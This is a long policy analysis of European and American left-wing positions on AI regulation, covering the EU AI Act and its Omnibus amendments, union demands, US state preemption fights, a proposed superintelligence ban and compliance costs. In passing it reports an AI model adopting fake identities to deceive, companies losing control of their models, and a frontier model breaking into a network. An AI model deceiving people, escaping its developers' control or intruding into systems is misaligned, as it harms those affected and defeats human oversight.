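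Vigenin's claim is too strong, because the shorter registration form gives the public less information about systems that companies have exempted from the high-risk rules. "Damage limitation" is a fair description of the deal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) credits the negotiators with stopping one of the Commission's worst proposals, which would have abolished that registration. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) adds that they kept the fundamental rights impact assessments despite pressure to remove them.

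EDRi still wanted Parliament to reject the changes. Its best argument is that if the EU reopens a law before it applies, companies can treat the waiting period as a second chance to weaken it. Naranjo (2026), in *The AI Omnibus*, wrote for the civil liberties group Liberties that the EU had adopted the changes in seven months without an impact assessment. But rejection would have brought the high-risk duties into force on 2 August, less than seven weeks later, before the standards were ready. It would also have at least delayed the nudification ban.

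The Left could oppose the deal without much risk of causing that outcome. If all 216 voting members of the three left-wing groups had opposed the amendment and the right had still abstained, it would have passed by 266 votes to 236. Three right-wing groups supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. One of them, the European Conservatives and Reformists, had said the simplification did not go far enough. On the left, *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French Socialists broke with the rest of the S&D group.

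### What the unions want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella organisation of national unions, called the AI Act "not suitable for regulating use of AI in the workplace" more than a year before Parliament passed it (ETUC, 2022). It asked instead for a directive under Article 153 of the EU treaty, which covers working conditions. Such a directive sets minimum standards, and member states can go further.

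ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* repeated the demand in March 2025 and said unions must be able to negotiate how employers introduce AI. In spring 2026, in a statement on the website of industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, the ETUC asked for a law that would:

- let workers challenge and overturn automated decisions about them
- give unions the data they need to understand how a system works
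- make union involvement compulsory when an employer introduces AI
- ban the processing of psychological data and personal data unrelated to work
- require a risk assessment before a system goes into use

The demand for bargaining goes furthest. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, whereas bargaining would let a union negotiate how the system is used. A union might, for example, accept shift-planning software on the condition that it never assigns anyone a late shift followed by an early one. Bargaining can also deal with local problems that lawmakers in Brussels would not think of. But it does little for people in workplaces without a union, so the ETUC also wants legal minimum standards.

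The unions also demand that the EU not weaken existing safeguards. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written by two ETUC officials, describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. It fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act would have required such records directly. Since the Omnibus, the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

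Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani rightly reply that a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. However, the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect for forklifts, so workers have lost a promised protection rather than an existing one. How much they have lost depends on what the Commission writes.

### Parliament's call for a "proposal"

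The unions' campaign had some success in Parliament. On 11 November 2025, its employment committee voted 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management (Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*). Algorithmic management is the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the report. Leïla Chaibi of The Left called it an excellent basis for a law, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, urged members to reject it.

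Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December, only after the EPP had removed the word "legislative". Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* corrected the agency's first report, because Parliament was no longer expressly asking for a law. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which was itself divided on the subject. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's deadlock.

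The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) still looks like a request for a law. Members asked for a proposal under the treaty article that the ETUC had cited, which provides for directives. They wanted employers to give workers written information about these systems and to consult their representatives before introducing software that directly affects pay, evaluation or working time. Consultation falls short of the bargaining the ETUC demanded, because employers must discuss their plans but can go ahead without agreement.

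The edit probably mattered more politically than legally. It let EPP members support new protections without committing to a directive, and 160 of the 169 who voted backed the resolution. The Commission plans to include the subject in its Quality Jobs Act, which it hopes to propose by the end of 2026. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken it, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

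### Why product-safety law fits the workplace badly

Campaigners object to the Act's product-safety model as well as its missing clauses. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a critical statement issued the day Parliament passed the Act, called it "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation". The left objects to how this model handles power at work. Product-safety law mainly deals with a manufacturer and the people who use its goods, but in the workplace the employer buys and uses the software, and the worker has to follow its instructions.

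Suppose a warehouse uses a program to set each worker's hourly target. The provider has tested it, its predictions are accurate, it treats men and women alike, and a trained manager can overrule it. It could meet all those requirements and still set a pace that exhausts people, because the employer has set it to maximise output. The Act requires providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, but it gives workers no say in the target, which is what they and the employer are likely to disagree about.

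EDRi makes a similar argument about machinery. Software in a machine can affect the pace of work, who gets which task and how closely a supervisor watches workers, but a manufacturer may describe these functions as optimisation or quality control. An inspector checking for physical hazards, such as crushed hands, may never consider these effects.

Defenders of the Act reply that it was never meant to replace labour law. Article 2 of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets the EU and member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. A country could therefore require an employer to get union consent before using the warehouse program. This is a significant exception to the Act's general bar on national restrictions.

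The exception for national laws that protect workers more counters the charge that the Act blocks stronger protection. However, the workers who most need such a law may live in countries where unions are too weak to obtain one. The exception supports the ETUC's case for a separate directive and also gives Socialists a reason to defend the Act as a minimum.

### Who writes the standards

As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, industry is better placed than consumer groups in the private bodies that write the Act's standards. EU rules entitle some public-interest groups, including the ETUC, to take part, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

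Some decisions that look technical are political. For example, someone has to decide how far a hiring program's error rates may differ between men and women before its training data no longer counts as "sufficiently representative". A stricter limit costs providers more money but means fewer women are wrongly rejected. Engineers at the companies that will have to comply are not well placed to make that choice for everyone else.

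The Act limits the standards bodies' power because the Commission decides whether to recognise a standard and can issue its own specifications instead. Following a standard also does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. But these safeguards depend on the Commission being willing to reject work that is already late, and in 2026 postponement was easier. The left had objected to making public rights depend on private drafting, and the late drafts delayed those rights by at least a year.

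### Police and migration

Campaigners criticise the Act's rules for police and border authorities most harshly. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition (2024), which supports migrants' rights, says the Act creates a separate and weaker legal framework for these authorities. For example, they register most of their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. A journalist could look up a program that ranks job applicants, but not one that assesses asylum seekers.

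In *EU* (2024), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the Act's bans but wanted complete bans on the most harmful biometric technologies. EDRi points out that the Act still permits emotion recognition against migrants. A border guard could use software that claims to detect lying from an asylum seeker's face, although an employer may not use similar software in a job interview. It is hard to justify giving the weaker protection to the asylum seeker, who has more to lose and usually less chance of finding a lawyer.

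Supporters reply that the Act still treats many of these uses as high-risk and requires outside approval for live facial recognition, which member states can restrict further or refuse to allow. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) accepted that the Act contains basic safeguards but said national governments would have to close "glaring loopholes". The Left's case for voting against the Act was strongest here, since relying on governments to close the loopholes is optimistic when they also run the police forces that want the technology.

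### Building European AI or limiting its use

Left-wing politicians generally agree that Europe depends too much on American technology. In the December 2025 resolution, all three groups voted for strategic public investment in AI and for "sovereign" tools that would keep companies and public bodies from becoming tied to suppliers outside the EU. The resolution also says employers should prioritize systems developed, trained and hosted in the EU. The ETUC also wants support for technological sovereignty, and competition rules to prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

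The argument for building European AI became stronger in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. A European hospital or tax office that depends on an American model could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington that European voters have no influence over. A publicly funded alternative would reduce that risk, and governments could attach conditions to the money.

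Arguments for limiting AI concern the resources it consumes and how it is used. When Parliament debated digital sovereignty, Vigenin said it meant more than building data centres and chip factories, and asked for "democratic control over digital infrastructure". He warned that large facilities in some countries already compete with citizens for resources, at a time of drought and water shortages. Digital-rights campaigners also do not consider surveillance acceptable just because the companies behind it are European. EDRi objects that the Act does not stop European companies from making surveillance technology that harms people outside the EU.

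The disagreement is mostly about priorities, and the parties have not split into two camps over it. Vigenin wants Europe to develop its own AI. The 2025 resolution says that workplace technology should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained", and every member of the three groups who voted supported the text as a whole. But money and electricity are limited, so a government that builds a large computing centre has to decide whether a public model is worth more than other uses of the same power, and appealing to "sovereignty" does not answer that question.

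Conditional public funding is the most promising compromise. A government could pay for a model that hospitals and schools need, publish its energy and water use, and forbid customers from using it to monitor employees' emotions. This would not satisfy people who think Europe should build far fewer data centres.

### Whether stricter rules would help American firms

Business groups worry that regulation will hold European AI back. The German AI Association warned in *Plenary Vote of the EU Parliament on the AI Act* (2024) that the Act could slow German industry. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, said the EU had concentrated almost entirely on rules and now had to put as much effort into investment. From there, one could easily argue that the left's demands would deepen Europe's dependence on America. If every new duty requires lawyers and testing staff, Google can spread the cost over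 far more customers than a start-up in Leipzig can, and the start-up may give up or sell itself to an American buyer.

The left usually answers that the rules apply to American companies too. Naranjo notes that those who blame European law for Europe's weakness do not explain why the same laws haven't stopped the technology giants from becoming more dominant. This is a good reply to the idea that regulation alone explains Europe's position, but it doesn't show that regulation is harmless to smaller companies, which may find the same duty much harder to afford.

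American companies have not acted as if the Act helps them. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay proposed in the Omnibus but wanted bolder changes. It asked the EU to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right*, van Sparrentak argued that uncertainty over the rules suited Big Tech and hurt European companies that had prepared for them. Still, a large company can dislike a rule and benefit from it if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

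The business objection is weakest against stricter rules for the largest models, because most of their developers are American. It is also fairly weak against the ETUC's directive, which would mainly bind employers, whoever supplied their software. An employer might buy less AI as a result, but it would have no new reason to prefer an American product. The objection is strongest against heavier duties on providers of high-risk systems, many of which are small European companies selling hiring or credit software. If the left wants stricter rules there, it should also support public help with testing and compliance. Giving priority to European suppliers would reduce dependence more directly, though employers would lose out wherever the European product was worse.

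## The American left: state protections, union bargaining and calls for a pause

The European left defends the EU AI Act but argues about whether it is strong enough. American unions and progressive Democrats have no federal AI law, so they have put most of their effort into state laws and union contracts. In 2026 some of them also began trying to stop the most advanced AI development.

These groups often work together but want different things. In April 2026 the leaders of many large unions joined Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs", as Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported. Two months later several union leaders rejected his plan to halt data centre construction.

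### Unions and the defence of state laws

The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions representing nearly 15 million workers, published its Workers First Initiative on AI in autumn 2025. ADMIN Magazine's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI* lists the initiative's eight principles, which include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training, and a role for workers in AI research. Some of these need a law on AI, but governments could pursue others through labour law, copyright law or their own purchasing.

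The federation lobbied against both attempts in 2025 to override state AI laws. It does want a federal law that states can go beyond, and in spring 2026 it signed a letter to Congress demanding one, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). By the letter's own account, not all states are acting, so defending California's laws does not help a warehouse worker in a state that has passed none.

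When the draft Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions responded "Hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Their statement makes the draft sound worse for workers than it was. States would have kept their labour, civil rights and privacy laws and their power to regulate how companies use AI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A state could probably still have required a human manager to approve dismissals.

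Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of 18 June, explains why this did not reassure unions. Its signatories, who included the Service Employees International Union, the public employees' union AFSCME and the Writers Guild of America West, argued that companies control a model's behaviour mainly through training, so a rule about behaviour is often also a rule about development. If a state prohibited a lending model from discriminating by race, the developer might have to retrain it, and could therefore claim that federal law had overridden the state's rule. A state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than spend years in court against some of the world's richest companies.

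The letter goes too far in saying that training is the only way to prevent dangerous behaviour, because companies can also filter a model's output or restrict who uses it. But its point about the cost of lawsuits is good, even if the states would eventually win. Clearer limits on preemption would have helped, and the FRONTIER Act of July partly provided them by naming the subjects on which states could not add new duties.

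Unions also stood to lose specific state laws. Tech Times reports that Rep. Lori Trahan's office named one of them, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, much as the AI Act does. Writers and artists need this information to find out whether a company has used their work.

*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares preemption to the 1994 North American trade agreement, which many unions blame for factory closures. The comparison helps explain why unions distrust a promise to create a national framework now and help workers later.

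Support from legislatures has not always been enough. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to stop software from firing workers without human oversight, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank close to the industry, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the unions' efforts to limit productivity would only slow the growth of wages and the economy. That could be true of a rule that stopped employers from automating work, but it is a poor argument against having a manager review dismissals, which takes little time and leaves the employer free to use the software.

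### What unions can win by bargaining

A union contract can set rules for AI without waiting for a legislature. The best-known example comes from the Writers Guild of America, whose film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their three-year agreement with the studios included these terms:

- AI is not a writer, and its output does not count as literary material under the contract.
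- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over is AI-generated.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.
- The guild can still argue that training AI on its members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

If a studio used software to generate a draft script and hired a writer to rework it, the studio had to disclose where the draft came from, and the writer did not have to share credit with the software. Credit matters because writers' later earnings from a film depend on it.

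The AI terms did not stop studios from generating scripts with AI, and they left the dispute over training data unsettled. A separate part of the agreement set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. These minimums may have done more for employment than the AI terms, since a studio that has to hire a minimum number of writers saves less by using software.

In 2025, after a strike of more than ten months, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won an agreement that requires video game companies to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so companies cannot use the replicas to keep working without them.

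*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief the Economic Policy Institute published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute in November 2026, says unions have also won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. It argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs. For instance, a nurse may know that an alarm system distracts staff at shift changes, a problem a legislator would probably never hear about.

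Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so the institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make unions easier to form and penalise employers who obstruct them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes sectoral bargaining, in which one negotiation covers a whole industry, and standards boards that set minimum conditions. A board for call centres could limit automated monitoring even at companies without a union. But all of these changes need legislation, so bargaining can replace an AI statute only for workers who already have a strong union.

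### The bill to ban superintelligence

In August 2026 Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if their systems became too risky to control. In September he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence outright rather than leaving the decision to the companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban.

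They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or any system that could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This difference matters because a model might equal trained professionals at many tasks long before it beats people at most of them.

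The bill would work as follows:

1. Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence. This ban is permanent.
2. Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, stops at once.
3. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and the rules are clear.
4. Companies that build or sell advanced AI then need a charter from the department. They must submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

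The AI Act uses the same threshold, but a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties, whereas this bill would require the developer to stop work.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A strict reading could cover models already in use. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, mentions a British government report on an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities. The new department would have to decide how much deception makes a model illegal.

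People who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call it wanted "a more measured approach".

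One weakness is that a president could control when the pause ends. A president who disliked the new department could leave it without staff, and the pause would continue whether or not anyone still thought it necessary. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules. The existing federal testing centre has struggled to keep a director, so both problems are plausible. Setting a date for Congress to review the pause would help keep it from continuing needlessly, and writing minimum standards into the law would help prevent weak rules.

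Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a US pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it does not address the fear that China would continue developing AI. In response to that concern, the bill directs the government to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls, but the US pause would start before any agreement existed.

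Irwin expected the bill to make no progress in 2026. A Democratic majority gives the sponsors a better chance of a hearing in 2027, but passing it would be at least as hard as passing the milder AI bills.

### The data-centre moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed to limit AI by stopping the construction of the buildings it runs in. The text of the bill, Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. Companies could neither build new AI data centres nor upgrade old ones until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

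- the federal government approves AI products before their release
- policies prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and receive no subsidies
- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- the data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards

Those laws would also have to lift the moratorium expressly. Congress would be very unlikely to agree on the whole list soon, so the "pause" could last for many years.

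Ocasio-Cortez gave government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills as her reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. A moratorium would directly address only the electricity bills, because companies could keep running surveillance tools and image generators in existing data centres. Its supporters can answer that the moratorium is meant as leverage, since companies that want to build data centres would have a strong reason to stop fighting the other laws.

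The idea has some local support. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft and Google withdrew a planned project after local opposition over energy and water, and that many local governments were considering temporary restrictions.

Union leaders at the AFL-CIO's June convention opposed the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Building unions see data centres as a source of well-paid work. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. The bill promises good wages and apprenticeships once construction resumes, but this does little for electricians who need work now. Requiring those conditions on current projects would suit the building unions better, though it would give up much of the moratorium's leverage.

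### Critics of corporate power

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is more concerned with who controls AI than with how capable it is. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that companies use AI to gain power over workers and the public, even when the products work badly. On this view, a law that only requires companies to describe their safety plans does not address the main problem, which is the power those companies hold.

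AI Now also signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. The signatories object that the draft's transparency and audit rules would not make any company produce a safe product or keep a dangerous one off the market. A similar objection could apply to the state laws they were defending, which also let each developer write its own safety framework. The signatories answer that states must remain free to pass stronger laws.

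Critics of corporate power distrust pledges for similar reasons. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under certain conditions, and says none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. A company that helps write a law can also turn its existing practice into the legal standard. It then looks responsible, avoids further duties and may impose new costs on competitors.

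Lawmakers still have a practical reason to involve developers, who know how their models fail and what a test costs. Without their input, lawmakers could write rules that nobody can follow. But Congress can require companies to disclose this information, and can take evidence from their employees, without letting the companies choose the standard. This would be a reasonable compromise if the regulator had enough of its own experts to check the information.

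### Public ownership

Some socialists think regulation is the wrong starting point because it lets a few private owners keep the profits from AI and decide what it is for. According to Fortune, Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Such a fund invests public money, and the government can spend the returns on services or pay them to citizens.

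A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to regulate them leniently. It might hesitate to block a dangerous model if doing so would lower the fund's value. Governments already face this conflict when they tax the companies they regulate, and keeping the fund separate from the safety regulator would reduce it.

A fund also does not let the public decide what AI companies build. The public would need its own computers and models to do that. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a small step toward this by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. A public laboratory could still build something unsafe, so public ownership would also need safety rules.

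### What the American left says about the EU AI Act

The American left seldom mentions the AI Act. The letter from the Economic Policy Institute and its partners, the June letter against preemption and the data-centre bill all deal with matters that the Act covers, but none of them refers to it.

AI Now is an exception. In an April 2023 policy brief signed by more than 50 experts and organisations, it urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose models and not to let developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Like Europe's Socialists and Greens, the signatories wanted to strengthen the Act, and the final text includes duties for developers of general-purpose models.

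The Act is an awkward model for opponents of federal preemption because it generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI. American unions do not want Congress to impose the same limit on the states. However, the Act makes an exception for national laws that favour workers, and unions could reasonably ask for the same exception in any federal bill.

The data-centre bill would also ban exports of chips to AI data centres in countries without laws comparable to the ones it demands. European law does not require government approval before a company releases a model and has no system for sharing AI companies' wealth. So the bill, taken literally, would probably cut off American chips to European data centres, including any that the European left wants to build with public money.

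### Whether AI is overhyped or dangerous

American unions disagree about what kind of threat AI is. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) calls many AI technologies "unproven and flawed". *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the August convention of the public employees' union AFSCME, says many officials use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services. But Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, has said that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

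Sceptics worry that talk of extinction makes AI products sound more impressive than they are and distracts from ordinary harm at work. The dangers are hard to dismiss as just marketing after the incidents of 2026, in which several companies lost control of their models. But the sceptics are still right that a particular tool may not work. A city could replace its benefits staff with a chatbot that gives wrong answers in the same year that a frontier model breaks into a well-defended network.

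Labor groups and groups focused on extinction risks from AI can often support the same laws. The AFL-CIO and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against those risks, both signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter on workers' rights. The two sides are more likely to disagree about how to spend money and time, for example whether a new regulator should first test frontier models or investigate hiring software.

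### Whether a pause protects workers or incumbents

The Sanders and Casar bill would pause new models but leave existing ones available, so it would do little for workers whose jobs today's models can do. A company could still replace its call-centre staff with software already on sale. The pause would give Congress time to pass other protections, but Congress might not pass any.

The bill could also help companies that are already ahead. They could keep selling their current models while newcomers could not train competing models above the threshold. A moratorium on new data centres would make existing ones more valuable and let their owners raise prices.

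The sponsors can reply that the leading developers would lose the most, since they could not release their next models, and that smaller developers could keep working below 10^25 operations. Banning upgrades would also stop the owners of existing data centres from expanding them. This is a fair answer for a short pause, but in a long one the leaders would earn years of revenue without new competition for their most advanced models, and afterwards they could more easily afford the lawyers and testing needed for a charter. The case for a pause therefore has to rest mainly on safety, and workers would need separate laws.

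### Whether to work with Republican populists

Fortune reported that Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House adviser. Axios names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the Republicans who have become more critical of AI. The left needs some Republican support to get a bill through the Senate, where Republican votes already helped defeat the moratorium on state laws.

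By working with Republicans on AI bills, the left risks giving credibility to politicians who oppose most of its programme, including on immigration and unions. These politicians might also drop workers' demands once they have won the parts they care about, such as protections for children. But the two sides can vote together on one bill without agreeing on everything else, and they already cooperate on some labour law. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill with the Democrat Cory Booker to speed up the first contracts of newly formed unions.

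Few other Republicans have gone that far. When the House last passed the PRO Act, in 2021, only five Republicans voted for it. Populists may help the left stop preemption or restrict frontier models, but unions will have a much harder time getting their votes for stronger bargaining rights.

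## What each approach costs developers, and whether it slows innovation

Opponents of the AI Act say it keeps Europe from catching up with the United States. This is hard to test, because the Act's most expensive duties, those on high-risk systems, do not start until December 2027. So far companies have paid for legal advice and preparation, and some have avoided products that might count as high-risk. The published cost figures for the high-risk duties are forecasts, and most of them are based on one study from 2021.

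### What the Commission's consultants estimated

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of complying with the Act's requirements in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, while the Commission was still drafting the Act. They assumed an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and priced the working time using a method from the German statistics office.

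| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

For a company that does none of this already, the total is about 17% of the development cost. Most companies already test their products and keep some records, and they get faster with practice, so the consultants lowered their estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to less than €19,000.

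The larger expense is a quality management system, meaning the written procedures a company uses to control its design, testing and record-keeping. Setting one up and getting a first product assessed would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. A company can spread most of this cost across several products. Medical device manufacturers usually have such a system already, but young software companies often don't.

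The consultants excluded outside legal advice and the revenue a company loses while its product waits for assessment. They also did not cover general-purpose models, which were not yet in the draft.

### The €31 billion claim

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. Many newspapers repeated the figure.

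CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied that the Center had misused its numbers. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Center had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed would be 10% of the total, and few companies would start with no compliance measures in place. CEPS was right about both errors. For example, the Act does not require a company that recommends songs to run bias tests, so the company will not have to pay for them.

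Ben Mueller, the Center's author, said his figure included quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reported that Commission staff said including them would be "misleading" because most AI companies already had one. Mueller had a better point about the share of systems that would count as high-risk, since every total depends on it. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. *EU AI Act*, by the lawyer Whittaker, describes a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups in which the share was a third or more. That would at least triple an estimate based on 10%. But the start-ups were judging their own products against an unfinished law, which later gained an exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

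Voss (2022), a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, criticised the official estimate for ignoring small companies that would give up on AI because of the cost. A company that abandons a product has no compliance costs, so studies of those costs miss the loss. Some companies had told Renda and colleagues that they might stay out of the regulated market. Voss's objection is more serious than the one based on the €31 billion figure, although nobody has measured how many companies have stayed out.

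### The Commission's figures in 2025

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, estimated the cost for all providers of high-risk systems at no more than €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Renda and colleagues had projected about €1.5 billion for 2025, but they assumed high investment in AI and an outside assessment of every high-risk product. Most providers are now allowed to assess their own systems, so their costs should be lower than projected.

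Commission staff estimated that a lack of technical standards would raise these costs by 34%. They based this on a survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance. About 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average comes to 34% only if they are all counted as expecting no increase. If they are excluded, the average is about 57%. Either figure supports postponing the duties until the standards are ready.

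Commission staff expected the Omnibus to save businesses and authorities €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping companies' duty to train their employees, which they assumed would save €1,000 per company, but the final amendment kept a weaker version of the duty. The Commission calculated that its rejected plan to abolish registration for exempted systems would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU. That is a small saving for losing public information about which companies claim the exemption.

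The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* calls the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". Looser rules can also add costs, for instance if companies have to work out what a new exception means.

### Small companies, large ones and those outside the high-risk class

Renda and colleagues give a formula for the cost to a company that has no quality management system and brings one high-risk product to market. Much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size.

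| Number of staff | Cost in the first year | Cost per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

A ten-person company that sells credit-scoring software would therefore pay over six times as much per employee as a 100-person company. The figures include outside reviews that the smaller company would probably not need, and the Omnibus has simplified some paperwork for small firms. However, the figures leave out the cost of lawyers. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a similar figure of about €200,000 a year for small companies that comply by following technical standards. It estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single standard.

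For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and civil society and held a workshop with 15 more. They concluded that the Act "itself is not the main obstacle". Companies had more trouble with its overlap with other EU laws on medical devices, machinery and finance. The German online bank N26 saw "more or less 90% overlap" between the Act's conformity assessment and the risk management rules that German banks already follow.

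Some of those interviewed were avoiding high-risk products, even when this lost them business. Others said that customers were turning to large suppliers because they assumed a big company's software would comply. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion complained that firms that took the law seriously had to spend a lot, while others "simply ignore it" because nobody was enforcing it yet. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they identify ways a law can hurt a small company beyond the cost of paperwork.

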